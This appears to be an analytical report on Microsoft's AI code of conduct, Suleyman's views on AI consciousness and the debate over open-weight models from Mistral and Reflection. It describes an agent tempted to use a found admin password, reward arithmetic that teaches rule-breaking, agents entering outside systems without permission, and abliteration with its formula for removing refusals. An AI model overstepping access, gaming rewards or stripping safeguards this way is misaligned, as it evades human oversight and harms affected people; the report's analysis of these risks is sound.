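Microsoft formed its superintelligence team on the day the essay came out. Fortune reported that until then, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred it from doing its own AGI research and capped how much computation it could use to train a model. Albergotti (2025) wrote in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that the team would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the team's formation as an attempt to catch up in a crowded race.

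Simonyan, the team's chief scientist, is known for his research rather than for public statements about AI risk. Suleyman has been the one to explain the team's approach. Simonyan may agree with all of it, but his job title doesn't establish that.

### The Humanist AI Code of Conduct

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Microsoft published draft rules for the models it builds itself, called MAI models. Suleyman described the draft to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). It is 37 pages long (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). The draft predicts that superintelligent systems will surpass people at most tasks in the next decade and calls containing, controlling and aligning them one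 of humanity's greatest challenges (quoted in MediaPost, *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft*, 2026).

Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, reports that models must put the code first, then the policies of operators (the businesses and individuals who build products on the models), then the preferences of users. A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide its actions from human auditors. When it works on its own, it needs an agreed stopping point and can't continue past it without new permission. It must fail at a task if succeeding would require "meaningfully" violating the code.

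Neither operators nor users can lift the code's absolute prohibitions. Gibson (2026) describes these in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* as bans on helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, making malicious deepfakes, and evading human oversight. The cyberattack ban includes writing exploit code, which security teams also use to test their own systems, so it will hinder some defensive work.

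Suppose a retailer's AI agent has to deliver a sales report by nine in the morning, and at eight the database rejects its login. In a shared folder, the agent finds an administrator's password that would let it finish in a minute, with a note inviting anyone who gets locked out to use it. Under the code, text in a file carries no authority by default, so the note doesn't count as permission. A model should also work with as little access as the job needs. The agent should therefore report the problem without using the password, and miss the deadline unless someone with the authority to grant it access does so. If it delegates the job to another agent, that agent must work under restrictions at least as strict as its own.

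It is harder to train a model to behave like this than to write the rule down. Reinforcement learning usually rewards finished tasks. Say a finished report scores 1, an honest failure scores 0, and using the password costs the model c points if the graders notice. If they notice with probability p, using the password scores on average:

(1 − p) − pc

This is above zero unless c is greater than (1 − p)/p. If the graders catch one violation in ten, the penalty has to be more than nine times the reward for finishing, or training will teach the model to use the password. Developers can also give some credit for an honest failure, but then they must keep the model from giving up on tasks it could have done properly.

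Microsoft hasn't had to show that it can do this, because it wasn't using the code to train its models when it published the draft. Microsoft opened a six-week public consultation and planned a revised version for around the end of the year, to guide model development from 2027. Hennis points out that the draft describes itself as a "north star" and not as a guarantee of how models behave now. The code also doesn't apply to other companies' models just because Microsoft uses or hosts them, so someone using a Microsoft product may be talking to a model that the code doesn't cover.

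### Forecasts, and the race to the frontier

Suleyman's forecasts for when AI will automate office work changed during 2026. In February he told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most tasks that involve sitting at a computer within 12 to 18 months, and he named accounting, law, marketing and project management. In June he said AI would automate mundane tasks but not take over white-collar jobs in the next 18 months, as Okemwa (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*. At a *Fortune* conference on 7 December, he said models would exceed human performance on "many, if not most" digital knowledge work tasks, probably in 2027 and "certainly by '28". Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*, says this forecast allows slightly more time than February's.

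The June and December statements are compatible because a model can be better than an accountant at most of an accountant's tasks while the firm still employs someone to deal with clients and answer for mistakes. The February statement differs from both because it predicts full automation, which is a much stronger claim than better performance. Its deadline falls between February and August 2027. Suleyman has also spent years selling AI for office work, which is a reason to treat the February prediction with caution.

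Suleyman bases his confidence on computing power. In December he said that training runs with 1,000 times today's computation were already "baked into the system", and that safety, alignment and containment were now the only things that mattered. In November he had said he was "really, really nervous" about AI that improves AI, which he called a dangerous capability. This fear follows from his 2025 essay, because each round of self-improvement would produce a new system that people would have to contain again, using safeguards they tested on its predecessor.

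Abhijith M B, who reported the November remarks, objects that Microsoft is still racing towards the frontier and putting AI agents on people's Windows 11 computers. When the superintelligence team started, however, Suleyman told Albergotti that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". In December he said Microsoft was "deliberately" two or perhaps three months behind the frontier because being right at the front costs so much.

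The second reply is more specific, but it adds little safety. If Microsoft stays three months behind the leading labs, it will have any dangerous capability three months after they do. That gives it a little time to learn from their accidents, but the leaders still have a rich competitor close behind them. It is also hard to tell how deliberate the gap is, because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI kept it out of this research until late 2025.

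Suleyman's better defense is the argument in his own book that a single company can't contain a technology by stepping back. To be consistent with that argument, he has to push for collective limits, and Microsoft has done some of this. Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" when the company published the code, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, and in November it signed the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration on AI safety. Neither Nadella's statement nor the declaration obliges Microsoft to slow down.

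### How sure can he be that AI doesn't suffer?

Suleyman sounds more certain about consciousness now than he did in 2025. In his August 2025 essay, he cited a survey that lists 22 theories of consciousness and admitted that the science of detecting it in machines was in its infancy. He claimed only that there was "zero evidence" of conscious AI so far, and promised to stay open to changing his mind. In December 2026 he said that nothing can suffer without a "biologically instantiated pain network", and that a model is only matrix multiplication.

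When Jeremy Kahn, *Fortune*'s AI editor, brought up research showing that models can form internal patterns that work something like pain, Suleyman answered that these patterns have no counterpart in biology. His answer assumes that consciousness requires biology, which is disputed. Some theories tie consciousness to living bodies, and he may be right. Others tie it to how a system processes information, whatever the system is made of, and under those theories the lack of biology doesn't settle the question. There is no agreed test for choosing between these theories.

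In the 2025 essay, Suleyman borrows the neuroscientist Anil Seth's analogy that simulating a storm doesn't make it rain inside the computer. But a computer that simulates a pocket calculator does add, and theories of consciousness differ on whether suffering is more like rain or addition. Calling a model matrix multiplication doesn't settle this, since one could equally describe a brain as an exchange of ions between cells.

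It isn't clear that Suleyman always holds the strict view that only living things can suffer. According to Knudsen (2026) in *Microsofts KI-sjef*, he wrote in a long post on X around the start of November 2026 that developers must draw the line before AI becomes conscious. Knudsen takes him to believe that this could happen, but software would need no such line if the strict view were true. Perhaps Suleyman meant AI that merely seems conscious, which would match his earlier essay.

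A LessWrong user commenting on a post that shared *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* called Suleyman's reasoning about consciousness poor and worried that he would end up dismissing every ethical concern about digital minds. The person who shared the essay saw it as an honest attempt to grapple with the future.

Suleyman has a more practical argument that doesn't depend on certainty. He told Kahn that controlling AI would become "much, much more difficult" if models began by consulting their own feelings. He was criticizing Anthropic, which has a model welfare team and lets some Claude models end conversations. He said Claude can leave when it feels offended or upset, while Anthropic says the feature is for rare, extreme cases of persistent abuse.

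This is a serious reason not to give models a say over their own shutdown, but a much weaker reason not to study their welfare. If models might suffer, people are trading that harm against control, and they need research to know how large the harm might be. A model trained never to claim feelings can't help them find out, because it would deny having feelings whether or not it had them. And letting a Claude model end an abusive chat doesn't reduce Anthropic's ability to switch it off.

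## Why do the founders of Mistral and Reflection AI defend open models?

Suleyman fears that powerful AI will spread beyond anyone's control. Mensch, Laskin and Antonoglou worry more that a few companies will keep control of it and set the terms for everyone else, so they favor releasing open-weight models. But they disagree about what AI will become, and the danger of releasing a model depends heavily on who is right.

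### Mensch on AGI, oil and Europe

Mensch doesn't believe in AGI as people usually describe it. He told the *New York Times* in 2024 that "the whole A.G.I. rhetoric is about creating God" and that he was an atheist. He compares AI to oil because both give power to whoever controls them. He sees the danger in an extractive economy, where the owners of a resource collect most of the wealth and everyone else pays them for access.

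The comparison with oil fits closed models much better than open ones, which suits Mensch's argument. Oil is scarce because its supply is limited, but a finished model is easy to copy and is scarce mainly because its owner keeps the weights private.

In October 2026 Mensch applied this argument to Europe, where some leaders were suggesting that the continent stop competing to build the most advanced models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* that he warned Europe would then get "leftovers". In an essay called "Build or surrender", Mensch argued that the owner of a closed model decides its price, what people may use it for and which versions stay available. He pointed to cloud services and software, for which Europe pays American companies more than €260 billion a year. In July he had warned businesses that closed providers keep their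 customers' data and compete with them, according to Stan (2026) in *Mistral CEO*.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and others think Europe will gain more from using frontier AI than from building it. Mensch's complaint about terms doesn't fully answer them, because it supports open models from any country. A German company that downloads a Chinese or American open-weight model also avoids the developer's prices and restrictions. Europe needs its own developer only if it expects Chinese and American developers to stop releasing good models, or if it doesn't trust the ones they release. Both worries are reasonable, since a downloaded model can fall behind within months.

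### The charge of negligence

On 29 September 2026, Mensch told CNBC that the American debate about AI safety "has been a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He named no particular failure in the remarks that Constantin quotes in *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026). But he added that companies need systems that can contain AI agents, so he most likely meant the incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents got into outside computer systems. Earlier that month, an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission.

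In June Mensch had accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing). franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reports that he thought they wanted regulation to stop competitors from catching up. The June accusation implies that the danger is exaggerated, while the September one implies that it is real. Mensch probably thinks that talk of catastrophe distracts from ordinary carelessness, which would reconcile the two accusations. Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) describes him as playing down apocalyptic risks.

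Anthropic's account of its own incidents partly supports him, because better containment can prevent a misconfiguration like the one involved. But stronger containment would only limit the damage from a reckless model, without making the model less reckless.

Mensch concedes that agents are hard to predict. When companies give them many tools, he told CNBC, "they can go and do things that you do not expect". Mistral therefore supplies its business customers with systems for monitoring their agents. It has no plans to slow the development of its advanced models. If the trouble comes from poor containment, as Mensch argues, a pause doesn't address it.

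Mensch also has a commercial reason to continue. He says the American labs' lead is "not extremely large", and Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year. A slowdown for every lab would keep Mistral behind the leaders, while one that applied only to the leaders would help it catch up. He may be right to suspect his rivals' motives, but his own are open to the same suspicion.

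### Laskin and Antonoglou on ownership

When Reflection unveiled Beam, Laskin said, "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own records and working methods keeps the result, even if the developer goes bankrupt.

Laskin's argument is strong for most organizations, because open weights are the only option that requires neither a willing seller nor a huge budget. But "by definition" goes too far, since a closed developer could sell a customer a private copy, and a rich enough company could train its own model.

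Reflection also argues that openness makes AI safer. The company writes in its mission statement, which Forlini quotes, that letting outsiders inspect a system allows more researchers to find its vulnerabilities and improve its safeguards.

Reflection's third argument is about China, whose developers make the most popular open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) presents Beam as an option for Western companies and governments that can't or don't want to use Chinese models. Reflection had agreed in May to supply models to the US Departments of Energy and War.

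The arguments about inspection and China are in tension. If outsiders could reliably find the flaws in an open model, a Western government could inspect a Chinese one and then use it safely. A government that still refuses to use it may have legal or political reasons, but it may also doubt that inspection would find a deliberately hidden flaw. That doubt is reasonable, and it also applies to accidental flaws in Western models.

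Unlike Mensch, Reflection's founders expect AI to go far beyond today's systems. The company describes its mission as building superintelligence and making it accessible to everyone, so that its power "is not captured by a few". In 2024 Laskin estimated that broad digital AGI, AI that can do most of the work people do on computers, might be three years away.

Neither founder seems to have said much in public since then about misuse or loss of control. In an interview about Beam's release, Antonoglou talked about efficiency. This is a serious gap given the founders' own forecast. If Laskin is right, Reflection may soon have to decide whether to give everyone a system that can do most digital work, whereas open models may remain something like ordinary software if Mensch is right about AGI.

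### What Reflection released

Reflection announced Beam on 5 October 2026 and released the weights on 16 October under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them, or about 5%, for each token (a word or piece of a word). This makes it much cheaper to run than a model of the same size that uses all its parameters.

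In *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, Marshall (2026) describes how Reflection trained Beam to be brief. The company used reinforcement learning, running Beam on tasks more than 100 million times over four weeks on 10,500 Nvidia chips. It rewarded good results and reduced the reward for unnecessary tokens. Antonoglou told Marshall that if a team does this naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task".

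Suppose a model earns 1 point for solving a task and loses 0.4 points for the tokens used in a serious attempt. If it succeeds 30% of the time, it averages 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 points, so it does better by giving up at once and scoring about zero. If it succeeds 70% of the time, it averages 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 points, so it does better by trying. Reflection's solution was a very large amount of training, which fits this arithmetic, because the penalty trains the model to give up until it becomes good at the tasks.

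The training seems to have worked as intended. Reflection says Beam needs a quarter to a third of the computation of rival Western open models. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, expects it to be among the most token-efficient open models for its level of ability.

Beam is some way behind the best Chinese models. In Reflection's own tests, it scores about as well as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in July and replaced in August. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Beam scored 30 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, tenth among open-weight models. The leader, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46. Beam also scored below the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents that use a computer's command line.

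Much less information is available about Beam's safety. In *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, Deutscher (2026) reports that Reflection released tools for measuring how customization affects the model's abilities and its "safety guardrails". These tools help careful developers avoid weakening the safeguards by accident. Deutscher reports no results from tests of whether Beam could help with cyberattacks or weapons, though Reflection may have published some separately.

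Mistral launched its newest large model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October. Mensch promoted it as able to work on tasks for hours at a time, so it is especially important to test how it behaves as an agent. It is unclear what safety results Mistral has published for it.

Ubicloud, a cloud company, found hardly any independent safety studies of open-weight models, so it ran its own. It compared Claude Opus 4.8 with three open-weight models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra). Claude did better on every benchmark, and its lead was larger when an automated attacker kept adapting its approach. The open models' final answers often looked safe even though their reasoning contained the secret or forbidden material, which tests that grade only the final answer would miss.

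### Why a release is hard to undo

The main objection to open weights is that a developer can't correct a mistake after publishing them, because it can't recall the copies people have downloaded and shared. Defenders of open models accept this. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Its 25 signatories include Microsoft, whose AI chief wrote a book about containment, as well as Mistral and Reflection.

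Whoever has the weights can also remove the safeguards. One way is to train the model on a small number of examples in which it complies with harmful requests. Another is abliteration, which deletes a model's tendency to refuse. As a model reads a request, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. Someone runs the model on requests that it refuses and on others that it answers, averages the lists for each group and subtracts one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, is a direction r that is associated with refusing. For any internal list x, the edit is:

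x′ = x − (r · x)r

This subtracts the part of x that points along r and leaves the rest unchanged. If the person builds the same change into the weights, the model rarely refuses anything and keeps most of its other abilities. Making the change takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the model.

The developer of an open model also can't monitor people who run it themselves. When someone uses a closed model to plan an attack, its developer may notice the requests, block the account and improve the safeguards for all users. If the same person runs Beam on rented chips, Reflection can't see the requests. It can publish a safer version, but the attacker has no reason to install it. Mensch proposes containing and monitoring unpredictable agents, but this only works for customers who want to do it.

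Beam's size is only a modest obstacle to using it. At two bytes per parameter, its 501 billion parameters need about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. But Reflection also released compressed versions, and at half a byte per parameter the model would need about 250 gigabytes, which a rented server can provide. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes releasing a model from giving people access to it, because access also depends on users' resources and technical skills. Many individuals can't use Beam's weights directly, but a criminal group with a modest budget probably can.

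### Inspection, power and distance from the frontier

The letter's signatories reply that closed models aren't safe by default. People can steal them, customers can misuse them, and outsiders may not notice when they fail. With open weights, many more people can look for problems, and defenders can use models about as capable as the attackers' to study attacks. The signatories compare this to open-source software, whose users find and fix one another's mistakes.

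However, a programmer can read a line of code and see that it is wrong, and nobody can do that with 501 billion parameters. Researchers can learn a lot from the weights, including by examining a model's internal workings, but they mostly have to test the model to find out how it behaves. Fixes also spread differently, because a company installs a software update to protect itself, while a fix to a model's safeguards protects other people from whoever is running it. The comparison therefore works well for flaws that hurt the user but badly for deliberate misuse.

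The risk of concentrated power is a better argument for openness. Even if closed models were safe, a few companies would decide who could use them and for what, and those companies might abuse that power or have to hand it to a government. Open weights limit their power because nobody can withdraw a model that people already have. Companies would still keep some of it, because training a new model is very expensive and Reflection could decide to keep its next one closed. Nvidia, which sells chips to both open and closed developers, also profits from having more developers.

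For now, the developers' best answer to safety concerns is that their models are some distance from the frontier. The harm a release causes depends on what it lets people do that they couldn't do already. Nine open-weight models scored higher than Beam on general ability, so withholding Beam would have denied attackers very little. But an overall score doesn't measure particular dangers, so developers still need to support this answer by testing what a model can do in areas such as hacking and biology.

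The companies' defense that they are behind the frontier also becomes weaker as they catch up, which both are promising investors they will do. Mensch says Mistral is only months from catching up with the big American AI companies, and Reflection wants to build superintelligence.

### Release in tiers

One compromise would make openness depend on test results. Before a release, the developer or an outside evaluator would remove a model's safeguards and train it further for dangerous tasks to see what it could do. If the model added little to what people could already get, the developer would release the weights. A more worrying model might go only to vetted researchers, or to customers through the developer's own servers, and the most dangerous would stay closed until defenses improved.

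OpenAI did something similar before it released two open-weight models in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested its capabilities. Even that version didn't reach the level that OpenAI's safety framework classes as high risk. This is the right kind of test for open weights, because attackers will remove the safeguards. It can still miss dangers that appear later, when someone finds a better training method or connects the model to new tools.

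Tiers would deny Mistral and Reflection some of what they want. Customers couldn't count on owning the best models, and whoever set the thresholds would have considerable power over competition, which Mensch suspects his rivals of seeking. Independent evaluators and thresholds published in advance would reduce that problem. On balance, the compromise seems better than a ban or a promise to release everything, since it leaves models like Beam open if they pass the evaluations and doesn't commit anyone to releasing a superintelligence.

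Governments have so far required little of this. FutureSearch notes that in August 2026 the White House exempted American open-weight models from security reviews before release. The exemption spares Reflection a delay, but it also removes a check at the last point when a release could be stopped.

Mistral signed the Paris Call of November 2026, which goes somewhat further on paper. Reflection isn't among the nine companies listed in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) or the ten counted in Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The organizers may not have asked Reflection to sign, so its absence doesn't prove that it refused.

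Developers who signed the declaration acknowledge that people may remove safeguards, particularly through abliteration, and that it is important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open weights. They promise to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration has no means of enforcement. The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk. The signatories promise to be able to shut down models, but only operations "within their control", which excludes copies that others have downloaded.
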